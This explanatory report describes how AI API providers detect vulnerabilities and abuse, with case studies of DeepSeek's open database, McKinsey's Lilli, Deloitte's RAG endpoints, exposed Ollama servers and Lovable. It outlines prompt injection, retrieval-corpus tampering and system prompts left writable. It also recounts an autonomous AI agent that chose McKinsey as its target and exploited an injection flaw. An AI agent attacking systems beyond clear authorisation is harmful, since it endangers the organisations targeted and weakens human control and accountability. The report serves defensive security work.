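# How AI providers monitor their own API endpoints for vulnerabilities and abuse

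## What an AI API exposes and what its provider can see

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models that run in data centres. Customers' programs send requests to these models and receive answers through an application programming interface (API). A bank's chatbot and a student's script may call the same model. Because the API must be reachable over the internet, intruders and rule-breakers reach it too. The provider therefore monitors it for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let people see or do what they should not, and for abuse, which is any use the provider forbids.

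Between 2024 and 2026, outsiders found AI companies' databases open to anyone, read other users' projects, sold access through stolen keys, and queried models in bulk to train rival models. How much of this a provider could have noticed itself depends largely on the records each request leaves.

### The path of one request

An endpoint is an address in an API that accepts a particular kind of request. OpenAI's data documentation lists more than two dozen, with separate endpoints for chat, file storage, audio transcription and fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's own examples). Requests usually pass first through an API gateway, software that applies the provider's rules and sends each request to the right service.

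Chandramouli and Butcher (2025), in *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, recommend that a service establish who the caller is, then what the caller may do, and only then examine the details of the request. The order matters because error messages from the last check can leak information. For example, if a service rejects a name because it is already in use, a stranger learns that the name exists. The guide, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as SP 800-228 and updated in March 2026, exempts generic filters against floods of traffic, which can run before anything else. Providers arrange the other checks differently, but a typical request to a hosted model goes roughly as follows.

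The first step is authentication, which checks who is making a request. The caller attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. A misconfigured service sometimes doesn't check the key. A stolen key is harder to deal with because it passes a check that is working correctly. The provider records the network address and time of each key's use, so the theft, if it is visible at all, shows up as a known key used from an unfamiliar address. The key also identifies only an account. Chandramouli and Butcher count at least two identities in every API call, the calling software and its end user, but a provider that sells to an app developer may learn only that the app made the call.

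The next step is authorization, which checks whether the caller may do or see what they requested, such as using a particular model or opening a file. The NIST guide distinguishes three ways this check can fail. It may be missing. It may be incorrect, as when the program tests the wrong person's permission or the wrong file. Or it may be insufficient, as when the caller has a right to the record, but the record contains a field, such as internal debugging information, that only staff should see. A refusal leaves a clear trace in the log, but when the check is missing, the log shows an ordinary successful request. An investigator can then spot the problem only if the log entry names the file's owner as well as the caller.

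The gateway then applies a rate limit, which caps requests over a short period. Chandramouli and Butcher distinguish this from a quota, the monthly allowance that a customer pays for. They advise setting limits per user over minutes rather than days. A limit of 24,000 requests a day allows almost the same total as 83 every five minutes, but a customer who reaches the daily limit can't make more requests until the next day. The five-minute limit causes only brief interruptions and spreads the load more evenly. Limits matter more than usual for AI services because each request uses expensive computation. They are weak against someone who spreads traffic over many accounts, because that person can stay under the limit on each account and appear to be many moderate customers.

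An input filter reads the prompt before or while the model does. Microsoft says that classifiers on its Azure OpenAI service check prompts and answers for harmful text and images and assign each a severity level. The filter records a category and a score. It misses abuse that uses prompts harmless in themselves, and harmful prompts in a form the classifier was not trained to recognise.

Then the model produces its answer, sometimes after reasoning that the provider hides from the customer, and sometimes after calling outside tools. The typical failure at this stage is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page redirect the model. The provider can record the prompt, the tokens (the word fragments it uses to measure text), the hidden reasoning and the tool calls, but it can't see what happens outside its own systems. OpenAI warns that data sent to a third party's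 tool server is subject to that party's retention policy.

An output filter examines the model's answer on its way back to the caller. A conventional web firewall compares traffic with the signatures of known attacks, which is little use against text that a model writes anew each time. In their NIST guide, Chandramouli and Butcher therefore recommend that filtering for generative AI scan the content itself for sensitive information and analyse the behaviour of whole sessions. The filter records a score and a reason when it blocks an answer, but an answer it wrongly approves looks the same as any other success.

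Finally, the service logs the request and charges the account. The log and billing records, together with account data and security alerts, make up the provider's telemetry, meaning the records it keeps of its own operation. The NIST guide sets a low minimum for a log entry: time, client, endpoint and whether the request succeeded. A provider can count requests from these fields, but it needs more information to judge whether a request was abusive. Logs can omit important details, and they can also become a target for attackers if they include full prompts, which contain whatever customers typed. Billing records contain no prompts, but they show how much each account used, and an unexpected bill can be a customer's first sign that someone else has its API key.

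### Ordinary web faults and faults particular to AI

Much of what can go wrong along this path is not specific to AI. The usual list of API weaknesses is the API Security Top 10, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. According to SC Magazine, the 2023 edition lists categories of common weakness rather than particular bugs. Three of the ten concern authorization. In an object-level failure, a user changes an identifier in a request and receives someone else's file. In a property-level failure, the user's own file includes a field meant for staff. In a function-level failure, an ordinary account can run an administrator's command. A database open to the internet falls under security misconfiguration, and also under improper inventory management if its owner had forgotten it. A leaked key fits best under broken authentication.

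The 2023 list dropped the 2019 edition's separate categories for insufficient logging and monitoring and for injection, in which text supplied by a caller runs as a command on the database behind the service. *What’s missing from the OWASP API Security Top 10 2023*, by the security software vendor Invicti, calls the loss of the injection category the most surprising change. It adds that OWASP did not derive the list from data, so the ranking does not measure how often each fault occurs.

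Once an engineer sees the request behind one of these faults, they can easily tell that the caller should not have received that answer. Faults particular to AI services are often different, because every check on the path can pass correctly. A customer who practises distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, has a valid key, permission to use the model and a paid bill. The damage comes from the collection of answers rather than any single one. Other callers combine documented features of an API to recover data that the provider meant to hide, such as a model's internal parameters or its reasoning. A valid customer can also use the model for something forbidden, such as breaking into a third party's network.

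OWASP's closest categories are unrestricted resource consumption and unrestricted access to sensitive business flows, which cover services that work as intended for one person but cause harm when someone automates them. The remedy is to limit volume, which makes copying a model harder but doesn't identify who is copying it. NIST's recommendation on generative AI deals mainly with sensitive information leaving an organisation and offers little on customers who want help with a crime. Both documents are therefore more useful for ordinary security faults than for abuse. The two problems can overlap, as when someone exploits an ordinary fault to steal a key and then uses it to make abusive requests to the model.

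### Five ways a provider learns of trouble

A provider can find open services most easily by scanning for them. Scanning compares the provider's endpoint inventory, its list of every address and service it exposes to the internet, with the services that respond. Chandramouli and Butcher think most organisations have incomplete inventories. Teams set up "shadow" APIs for debugging and never document them, and "zombie" APIs stay in service after their replacements arrive, without the newer protections. Chandramouli and Butcher's guide recommends scheduled scans, a named owner for each API and regular comparison of declared endpoints with live traffic. A scan can show that a database responds without a password, but it will rarely show that one customer can read another's project, because that depends on which customer should own which project. Scans also do not cover suppliers' systems.

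Testing goes further into the service's logic. Staff or hired specialists attack the service, and automated tests try each command from accounts that should not have access to it. But testers find the flaws they think to look for in the version they were given, and the next release may introduce new ones. Testing also doesn't reveal whether somebody has already exploited a flaw, so the provider has to check its logs for that.

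Anomaly detection software uses telemetry to compare an account's current traffic with its past traffic or with other accounts, and raises an alert at a spike in volume, a run of refusals or a key used in a new country. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes automated alerts and a security team on call around the clock. Anomaly detection can miss a patient intruder or an account that was abusive from its first day, because their activity differs little from what the software treats as normal. It also can't monitor systems that send no telemetry, and an alert is of no use until a person or a program acts on it.

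Abuse monitoring means examining requests, outputs and account behaviour for uses that the provider forbids. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft runs the classifiers described above and searches their results for repeated patterns. Employees may then confirm or correct the finding, and past a certain threshold of abuse Microsoft notifies the customer and takes action. Abusive end users are harder to detect when a customer resells the model inside its own product. Microsoft says it relies on user information that customers send with their calls, and without it a thousand people can look like one account. Abuse monitoring also covers only traffic to the model, so it cannot detect someone who copies an exposed database without sending a prompt.

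The remaining source is reports from customers, journalists, other companies and independent researchers, some of whom take part in bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Outsiders find problems because they do not share the provider's assumptions about which systems exist. However, they see only what they can reach from outside, and they cannot check the logs to find out who reached the same systems before them. Their reports may arrive late or go to an inbox that nobody reads, and the first outsider to find a flaw may exploit it instead of reporting it.

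### Measuring detection

Detection time is the time between the start of a compromise or exposure and the moment the provider learns of it. If a database is open for three weeks before anyone accesses it, a company can make its detection look faster by counting from the compromise instead of the exposure. Detection time doesn't include repair, so a provider may detect a flaw within an hour and still leave it open for a month.

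Two further measures describe how well a detector separates bad accounts from innocent ones. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts or events that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts or events that are truly bad. They have different denominators, and it is easy to quote one as if it were the other. Write $b$ for the share of all accounts that are bad, $d$ for the share of bad accounts that the detector catches and $f$ for the false positive rate. Then

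$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

When $b$ is very small, the second term in the denominator can dominate even if $f$ is also small, in which case most flagged customers are innocent. A provider therefore can't show that automatic suspensions are safe by publishing only a low false positive rate. Precision alone isn't enough to judge a detector either, since one that flags only a single blatant offender and misses a thousand others has perfect precision.

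### What data retention leaves to examine

All of this depends on the records still existing. For privacy reasons, providers delete prompts and answers quickly, and some customers have contracts under which the provider does not store them at all. The table gives the main terms for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose rules are easiest to compare. The terms come from OpenAI's current documentation, Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *Covered Models*, and an older Anthropic page, *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

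| Arrangement | Prompts and answers available for monitoring | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Up to 30 days on most endpoints | Longer where law or protection from harm requires it; none for audio transcription |
| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention | None in the monitoring logs | Images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic, most models | At most 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged content, 7 years for classifier scores |
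| Anthropic, zero data retention | None after the answer returns | Flagged content, up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | At least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations and legal duties |

Anthropic's pages differ slightly on the third row. In the older one, Anthropic promises deletion within 30 days, while *API and data retention* describes conversation content as not retained by default outside the Covered Models. Thirty days is a safe upper bound for unflagged content.

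Suppose an intruder starts using a stolen key on 1 March and the provider finds out on 15 April. If the provider keeps logs for 30 days, the oldest surviving prompts date from 16 March. The provider has lost the first two weeks of prompts, which would have shown how the intruder started and perhaps what else was taken, and it loses another day of prompts each day until someone suspends the deletion. It may also be unable to determine when the intrusion began, and therefore how long it took to detect.

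Under zero data retention, a provider can still see some information about an account's activity. OpenAI's exclusion applies to customer content, and OpenAI classes usage statistics and billing information separately as "system data". Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with such agreements. A provider can therefore see that an account's traffic tripled overnight, but it usually cannot reread the traffic to learn why, or run a better classifier over last week's prompts after discovering a new kind of attack. On Azure, Microsoft also exempts customers approved for modified abuse monitoring from human review. Anthropic notes that when customers use its model Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, any retained data stays with the cloud company.

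The loss is greatest for misuse that is invisible in a single exchange. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager gives the example of somebody who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A defender could ask either question. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also argues that a provider has to store data and correlate it across time and accounts, and adds that the theft of a customer's credentials is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. For this reason, Anthropic required 30-day retention from June 2026 for its most capable models, the Covered Models in the table. By November these were three versions each of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

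Both companies have since looked for a way to monitor without holding the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks under zero retention assess each interaction separately. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, runs automated checks across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but no text. It can act on the alert but can verify it only if the customer chooses to share more, so the detector's precision matters a good deal. OpenAI also reserves the right to end zero retention for particular customers on particular models, with written notice, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

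Anthropic's counterpart, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, likewise lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts and sends flags directly to them for review. This works well when a key is stolen, because the customer is the victim and knows best what its own staff were doing, but less well when the people who receive the flags are responsible for the misuse. The system was due to arrive in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models for their internal applications. Real-time filters stay on for these customers, but no history is stored, although Anthropic considers it essential for these models.

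## Services left open to anyone: DeepSeek's database and McKinsey's Lilli

Retention rules determine how much a provider can learn from requests to its model, but they make no difference when someone reaches the provider's data without going through the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and McKinsey, the consulting firm, each ran a service through which strangers could reach its data without a password. Both companies closed the gap after outsiders reported it.

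### DeepSeek's log database, January 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek became famous for R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a lower cost. The cloud security company Wiz decided to assess DeepSeek's external security. It first listed DeepSeek's subdomains, the separate names under deepseek.com that lead to different services, by searching public records (passive discovery) and trying likely names to see which responded (active discovery). It found around 30 internet-facing subdomains, most of which led to services meant for the public, such as the chatbot, a status page and the API documentation.

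The researchers then looked for services other than the websites. A port is a number that identifies which program on a server a connection is for, and websites normally use ports 80 and 443. Two other ports were open on two of DeepSeek's hosts, one with a name beginning with "dev". Both ports led to a database that required no password. It ran on ClickHouse, open-source software that companies often use to store and search logs. Wiz says it found the database within minutes.

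Anyone who connected to the database could send it commands from a web browser. Wiz requested a list of its tables and found one with more than a million log entries, the oldest dated 6 January 2025. The entries contained users' chats in plain text, API keys, directory structures and references to DeepSeek's internal endpoints. Providers collect telemetry partly to detect intruders, but here it contained data an intruder would have wanted.

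According to Wiz, the database gave strangers full control over its operations, not just the ability to read it. Depending on how DeepSeek had configured the software, some queries might also have fetched passwords and other files from the server itself. Wiz didn't try this, and its researchers say they ran nothing more intrusive than commands that list what is there. Wiz saw enough of the million exposed entries to describe their contents, but it offers no evidence that anyone copied them. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's co-founder, told Reuters, in a report that ThePrint carried, that the database was so easy to find that others had probably found it too. That is a reasonable guess, but only the database's connection records could show whether anyone did, if DeepSeek kept any.

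According to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, Wiz didn't know whom to contact, so it reported the problem to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Nobody replied, but the article says the database was closed within half an hour. Luttwak said it took less than an hour, and CyberScoop reported that it happened "within hours".

The detection time is hard to establish because the date the exposure began is unknown. CyberScoop reports that Wiz discovered the database earlier in January, before publishing its findings at the end of the month. The oldest log entry doesn't show when the exposure began, because DeepSeek may have deleted earlier entries or opened the ports after it started the log. Nir Ohfeld, who leads vulnerability research at Wiz, told Wired, as quoted by Futurism, that exposures like this are usually in a neglected service that takes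 hours of scanning to find, whereas this one was "at the front door". DeepSeek would also have found it with a routine scan of every port on about 30 hosts.

### How an automated agent got into Lilli

At McKinsey, the fault lay in individual endpoints of a working service, so a port scan alone would not have been enough to find it. Staff use Lilli, the firm's internal AI platform, to chat with a model, analyse documents and search more than 100,000 internal files. McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change* describes how the firm built the first version in about five weeks in 2023, tried it on 200 people and opened it to all employees by October of that year. By early 2026 staff were sending it more than 500,000 prompts a month.

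That figure comes from CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. CodeWall is a start-up that sells automated security testing, and its founder, Paul Price, is its only employee. Its product is an AI agent, a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Price told The Stack, a technology news site, that he asked a model for high-profile organisations with published rules for outside testers and it picked McKinsey.

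On 28 February 2026, the agent started with only a domain name. It found Lilli's API documentation open to the public, which described more than 200 endpoints. Most required a login, but 22 did not. One of the 22 saved users' search queries to a database, and an injection flaw let callers add their own commands.

Lilli's developers had guarded against the usual form of this flaw. They passed the values in each request to the database separately from the command, so the database would treat them only as data. But each value came with a field name, and the code copied the field names straight into the command. Error messages from the database repeated those names, which showed the agent that its text was reaching the command. After fifteen more attempts, the agent received live data. CodeWall says the agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours of starting, and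 Price put the cost of model usage at $20.

Price also said that McKinsey's own tools and hired testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. CodeWall ran ZAP, a widely used open-source scanner, against the same system, and ZAP missed it too. This is plausible, according to an independent commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), because most testing tools try unusual values rather than unusual field names. That limitation excuses missing the injection flaw but not the 22 open endpoints, which McKinsey could have found by calling each documented endpoint without logging in.

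### What was reachable and what anyone took

According to CodeWall, the agent could reach, among other things, 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 57,000 user accounts, 384,000 AI assistants that staff had set up, and 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches. It could also read individual employees' search histories by combining the injection flaw with a missing ownership check.

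CodeWall also counts 728,000 files, but accounts differ on whether a stranger could have opened them. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes this as a list of file names. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the firm stored the files themselves separately and that they were "never at risk". CodeWall's post says that the names alone were sensitive, but also mentions a direct download address for each file. Both sides agree that the names were visible, and a name can reveal a client or a deal.

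The two sides also disagree about what the agent accessed. McKinsey says in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) that an investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that this researcher or anyone else without permission had accessed client data or confidential client information. That finding could be consistent with 46.5 million open messages. The commentary on CodeWall's claims points out that CodeWall does not distinguish between what the agent could have reached, what it opened and what it took away. A database can report how many rows a table holds without showing their contents, so the large figures could come from counting. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of how much its agent read.

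CodeWall says its agent retrieved live production data and a real employee's identifier, but accessed only what it needed to confirm each flaw. McKinsey's denial covers client data but not employee data, so both statements could be true as worded. Price says McKinsey's staff read and amended his post before he published it. That gave them a chance to object to the numbers, but it doesn't mean they confirmed them.

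McKinsey's finding also depends on how far back its logs went, and its statement doesn't give the period that the investigation covered. The evidence indicates that the agent could reach a very large amount of data and confirms that it read a small amount. There is no known bulk theft.

McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that tell the model how to answer and what to refuse, in the same database. CodeWall counted 95 sets of prompts and model settings. Because the flaw allowed writing to the database, an attacker could have edited the prompts and changed the advice consultants received, without stealing data or touching Lilli's code. CodeWall doesn't claim to have altered any prompt.

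It does claim that such a change "leaves no log trail", which the commentary rightly calls too absolute. Databases can record every change to a table, and some companies keep earlier versions of their prompts, but somebody has to set this up. A simple safeguard is to store an approved copy of each prompt elsewhere and compare it with the live one every few minutes, which would catch a change whichever flaw the intruder used.

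### From report to repair

CodeWall emailed McKinsey's security team on 1 March. McKinsey's head of security replied on 2 March and asked for detailed evidence. The same day, the firm closed all the open endpoints, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the API documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March, and McKinsey issued a statement on 11 March. The person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the firm heard at the end of February, slightly before CodeWall's date. McKinsey says it fixed the problem "within hours", apparently counting from when it confirmed the report.

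Neither company mentions an internal alert on 28 February, though the agent's activity should have been easy to notice. Without logging in, the agent caused a run of database errors at an endpoint meant for saving searches, which then started to return data. An alert on either pattern could have reached McKinsey a day before the email did. The flaw may have gone undetected for much longer, since Price's remark about two years of failed tests suggests that it was nearly as old as Lilli.

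The commentary makes three objections to CodeWall's conduct. The first is that letting an AI agent choose whom to attack leaves serious questions about control and liability. The second is that nine days probably isn't enough for McKinsey to check whether somebody else had already used the flaw. The third is that a published disclosure policy may not authorise an outsider to explore a production database. Price thinks it does, and says he asked McKinsey for a promise of legal protection when he reported the flaw. The uncertainty about authorisation matters for monitoring because a provider that spots an unannounced tester can't tell from the traffic alone whether the tester will report the flaw or sell it.

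### Deloitte's retrieval documents

A third case concerns the documents that an AI service consults. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and gives the model both. Someone who can add a document to the collection can influence the answers without changing the system prompt.

AI Assist for Customer, a hosted product of the consulting firm Deloitte, had endpoints that required no login, according to CVE-2026-57476, *Deloitte AI Assist for Customer unauthenticated RAG corpus read and write* (2026), in the CVE Program's public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An outsider who knew certain additional parameters could use those endpoints to read the document collection or insert text into it. The entry credits the discovery to Karim El Labban of the security firm Zero Tolerance.

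Two related entries describe milder faults in the same product. *CVE-2026-57474* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, covers a fault that disclosed configuration details to strangers and could have helped an attacker prepare. *CVE-2026-57475 Detail*, from the US vulnerability database, NVD, covers a fault that let strangers add to the configuration, although the system didn't use what they added. If the leaked details included the additional parameters, which the public entries leave open, the obstacle to reading the documents was small.

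On a common severity scale from 0 to 10, the document flaw scores 4.8 and the configuration leak 5.3. The scale accounts for how hard a flaw is to exploit, so the need for extra parameters lowers the document flaw's score. A provider that repairs flaws strictly in order of score would have fixed the leak first, even though false documents in a customer-service assistant seem worse than a leaked configuration.

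Deloitte dealt with all three on 25 March 2026 by restricting network access to the endpoints and requiring a login. The catalogue entry appeared on 10 July. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists no exploitation, but this covers only known attacks and isn't based on a search of Deloitte's logs. As with Lilli, outsiders could reach the data, and there is no public evidence that an attacker took or changed any of it. The entries don't give the number of documents or the date the exposure began, so its scale and detection time can't be compared with Lilli's.

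### Building an endpoint inventory

Wiz and CodeWall both started by working out which addresses existed. A provider can do the same for itself, and can also use its own internal records. It needs several sources because each one is incomplete.

Certificate transparency logs are a good place to start looking for hosts that a team set up without telling anyone. A website needs a certificate to encrypt its traffic, and the organisations that issue certificates normally enter each one in a public log, along with the host's name, so that domain owners can spot certificates they never asked for. A provider can search the logs for its own domains and repeat the search daily, because new certificates appear soon after issue. The logs omit servers that have no public certificate and the individual names behind a wildcard certificate, which covers every name at one level of a domain.

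Records from the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses, fill some of these gaps. Wiz had to guess or search for DeepSeek's names, but DeepSeek could have exported the list. The export also shows names that still point to servers the provider has given up. But it won't include a machine that people reach only by its numerical address, or a domain that a team registered on its own.

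The provider can find machines without names through its cloud accounts. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud companies let customers list every machine, public address, storage area and firewall rule in an account. The provider may see from a firewall rule that a database port is open to the whole internet before anyone has connected to it.

This works only for accounts that the provider knows about, so it misses an account that someone opens with a personal credit card to rent a server. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) advises groups outside the IT department that deploy an AI system to work with IT to identify where the system runs and confirm that it meets the organisation's standards. Payment records can reveal some of the accounts that the provider doesn't know about.

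The provider then merges these lists and scans every port on every address from outside its own network, noting which program responds and whether it requires a login. Certificates and DNS records might have given DeepSeek the names of its two hosts, but only the port scan or a check of the firewall rules would have revealed the database.

After finding its hosts, the provider still has to find all the endpoints on them. It collects API specifications, which are machine-readable lists of an API's endpoints, the inputs each one takes and whether it requires a login. It then compares these with the application's code, the gateway's settings and recent traffic. The provider should investigate any endpoint that receives traffic but appears in no specification, and any that requires no login. Some endpoints, such as the login page, have to be open to anyone. For these, the inventory should name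 the person who decided that the endpoint could stay open.

Specifications can also be wrong about which endpoints require a login, so the provider calls every endpoint without credentials and checks that each request is refused. McKinsey had documentation for its 200-odd endpoints, so a short script could have found the 22 that accepted requests without a login.

### Why a forgotten service stays out of the logs

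Monitoring software reads the records that other systems send to it. When engineers set up a server, they usually have to install a program that forwards its logs or route its traffic through a gateway that keeps them. If a team skips this step for a temporary server, the monitoring software receives nothing from it. In practice, the server then doesn't appear on the dashboard, whether it is unused or a stranger is copying its contents.

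This can happen even on a known domain, as it did with DeepSeek's database. Connections went directly to the database's own ports, not through the chat service, so engineers could have examined every request to DeepSeek's chat API without finding any trace of Wiz.

A well-monitored server probably logs requests to a forgotten endpoint, but alerts tend to depend on failed logins, refusals and unusual behaviour by known accounts. An endpoint without a login produces none of these, and its callers have no account history to compare their requests against.

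With an inventory, the provider can check for both problems without predicting how an attacker will behave. It can raise an alert for any listed host that hasn't sent logs in the past day. It can also check its cloud companies' network records, which show connections to a machine even when the machine keeps no logs. Finally, it can count each endpoint's successful responses to callers who hadn't logged in, and investigate any endpoint that gives such responses but isn't on the approved list of open endpoints.

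### How common open AI services are

Beyond DeepSeek and McKinsey, much of the exposure lies with organisations that run AI software on their own servers. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* (2026), Marr searched certificate transparency logs for names beginning with "ai." or "llm." and for names associated with popular AI tools. The survey was for Intruder, a company that sells scans of this kind. The search found just over 2 million hosts with about 1 million exposed services. For four products, Marr counts the installations on the internet and those open without a login, and the percentages below are calculated from these counts.

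| Product | What it does | Found on the internet | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs models on the owner's machine | 5,200+ | 1,652 | about 31% |
| Langflow | Builds AI workflows | 300+ | 25 | about 8% |
| Flowise | Builds AI agents and workflows | 2,650+ | 92 | about 3% |
| Open WebUI | Provides a chat page for models | 12,000+ | 24 | 0.2% |

Ollama's rate is more than a hundred times Open WebUI's. Marr read the source code of several projects and found that many leave authentication off by default. This suggests that default settings matter at least as much as the carelessness of the people who install the software.

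To get the Ollama figure, Intruder's researchers sent the word "Hello" to each server that listed a model, and 31% answered. The true share of open servers could be higher, since some of the rest may have been overloaded or broken rather than protected by a login. Marr concludes that the problem is growing, because an earlier Cisco study found 18% of servers open in September 2025. The two samples may not be comparable, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

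Marr acknowledges that searching by name captures "merely a slice" of what exists. It favours organisations that give their servers descriptive names and certificates, and misses hobbyists' machines on home connections. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, searched across the internet for Ollama servers and found 175,108 in 130 countries over 293 days.

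That total is over thirty times Intruder's, but it counts every host that was reachable at any time in those months, even if it wouldn't have answered a prompt. More than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared repeatedly and accounted for roughly three quarters of all sightings, so 23,000 is probably a better guide to how many were open for long periods. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of nearly a fifth of the hosts, which makes it hard to find their owners and warn them.

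Most of these servers run models that anyone can download, and the companies that made the models cannot see what happens on them. Some pass requests on to paid services. Across all the servers it examined, Intruder counted 518 models that were actually connections to well-known commercial models, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A stranger's prompt sent through such a server reaches the provider with the owner's valid key and from the owner's usual address. A provider that looks for keys used from unfamiliar addresses would see nothing wrong, although it might notice that the customer's usage had grown or changed in kind. Marr also found chatbots built on Anthropic's Claude that displayed their owners' API keys in plain text, and anyone who copied a key could use it from anywhere.

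## Project data open to other users: Lovable, 2026

Lovable is a Swedish company whose customers build apps by describing them to an AI model. For almost eleven weeks in early 2026, anyone with a Lovable account, even a free one, could read the source code of some other customers' projects and the conversations in which they had built them. Lovable did require a login, whereas DeepSeek's database and 22 of Lilli's endpoints gave data to callers who hadn't logged in.

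### When a service never compares owner with caller

This fault is broken object-level authorization, one of the three authorization failures on OWASP's list. An object here is any single record that a service stores, such as a project, a file or a chat. Suppose user A logs in and requests project 1002, which belongs to user B. The service checks that A's login is valid and that A's account may use the function for viewing projects, then sends A the project. It should also have checked who owns the project and refused the request, but the program lacks that check. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, likewise describes the fault as checking permission for the function but not for the object.

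According to Auth0, which sells login software, this was the most critical risk to APIs from 2019 to 2023. Developers can easily introduce it because they have to repeat the comparison in every function that takes a project number, and one omission is enough. Long random identifiers make other people's projects harder to guess. An engineering guide, *[BEE-2008] OWASP API Security Top 10*, recommends them as an extra layer of defence but not as a substitute for the check. People can still reveal an identifier by sharing a link that contains it.

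### How Lovable reopened its public projects

When Lovable launched in November 2024, any other user could open a "public" project and see its code and its owner's chats with the model. Free accounts could create only public projects. The company wanted newcomers to learn from each other's work, but many customers thought "public" referred to the finished app, not the chats.

Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In March 2025, the company stopped its API from returning the code and chats of public projects. In November 2025, it made new projects private by default, but existing public projects stayed public. On 3 February 2026, a change to its backend software accidentally undid the March 2025 restriction. In an earlier statement, reproduced in CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*, the company said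 it was unifying its permissions at the time.

The first outside report arrived on 22 February through HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other firms. HackerOne's staff closed that report and several later ones without passing any to Lovable's security team. A researcher who posts on X as @weezerOSINT says they reported the flaw on 3 March. On 20 April, the researcher described it publicly, and Lovable fixed it within two hours.

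The exposure therefore lasted 76 days. Outsiders needed at most 19 days to find the flaw, and it stayed open for another 57 days after somebody reported it. Lovable's detection time depends on whether HackerOne counts as part of the company. Lovable says it should treat HackerOne as an extension of its security team, in which case it learned of the flaw after 19 days but failed to understand the report. If only employees count, detection took 76 days.

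### What other users could read

Lovable says that a logged-in user could read a public project's code and chats if they had its link, and that private projects were never affected. According to Glitchwire's *Lovable.dev fixed a critical bug for new projects* (2026), a summary on a small news site, the researcher could also list other users' public projects from a new free account. If the researcher is right, requiring a link protected very little, because users could find projects without being sent one. Lovable's report doesn't address this.

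The two sides also disagree about the extent of the damage. Lovable describes an exposure of code and chats, but code often contains passwords for other systems. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* (2026) reports that the researcher found database credentials in the code of a project belonging to Connected Women in AI, a Danish non-profit. The database held the names, job titles and LinkedIn profiles of real people, including some at Accenture Denmark and Copenhagen Business School. None of them had chosen a visibility setting on Lovable. The chats were also sensitive, because customers paste error messages and passwords into them when asking for help. The researcher said that one project's chats included names, email addresses and dates of birth, and Dharampal-Hornby (2026), in *Lovable denies mass data breach*, found that screenshots appeared to confirm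 this.

The number of affected projects is unknown. The Next Web and an AI-generated OECD summary, *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw*, both say thousands, but neither gives a source, and Lovable has not given a figure. The Next Web also says that employees of Nvidia, Microsoft, Uber and Spotify reportedly have accounts tied to affected projects, though this doesn't show that any of those companies' own data was exposed. On 22 April Lovable was still working out which public projects other users had viewed.

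### A denial and two corrections

In its first statement, on 20 April, Lovable denied that it had suffered a data breach. It blamed unclear documentation and said that chats were no longer visible and that the code of public projects was intentionally visible. Later that day the company apologised, admitted that it had accidentally made chats visible again in February, and said that HackerOne's staff had taken the visible chats for intended behaviour. Two days later it took responsibility for the outdated instructions that had misled HackerOne's staff. It also corrected some of its dates and said that the February change had exposed both chats and code, contrary to its March 2025 decision.

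So on 20 April the company was still publicly defending access to code, though by its later account it had withdrawn that access more than a year before. Its first statement seems to contain the same mistake that the HackerOne staff made, probably in both cases because Lovable had no single up-to-date description of who was allowed to see what.

The researcher also accused Lovable of protecting new customers and abandoning old ones. In posts quoted in The Stack's *Lovable spews user data says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* (2026), they said they had requested two projects by the same developer through the same endpoint. Lovable blocked the request for the project from April 2026 but returned all the code of an older one. The researcher concluded that Lovable had received the March report, marked it as triaged (assessed), and then added ownership checks for new projects only.

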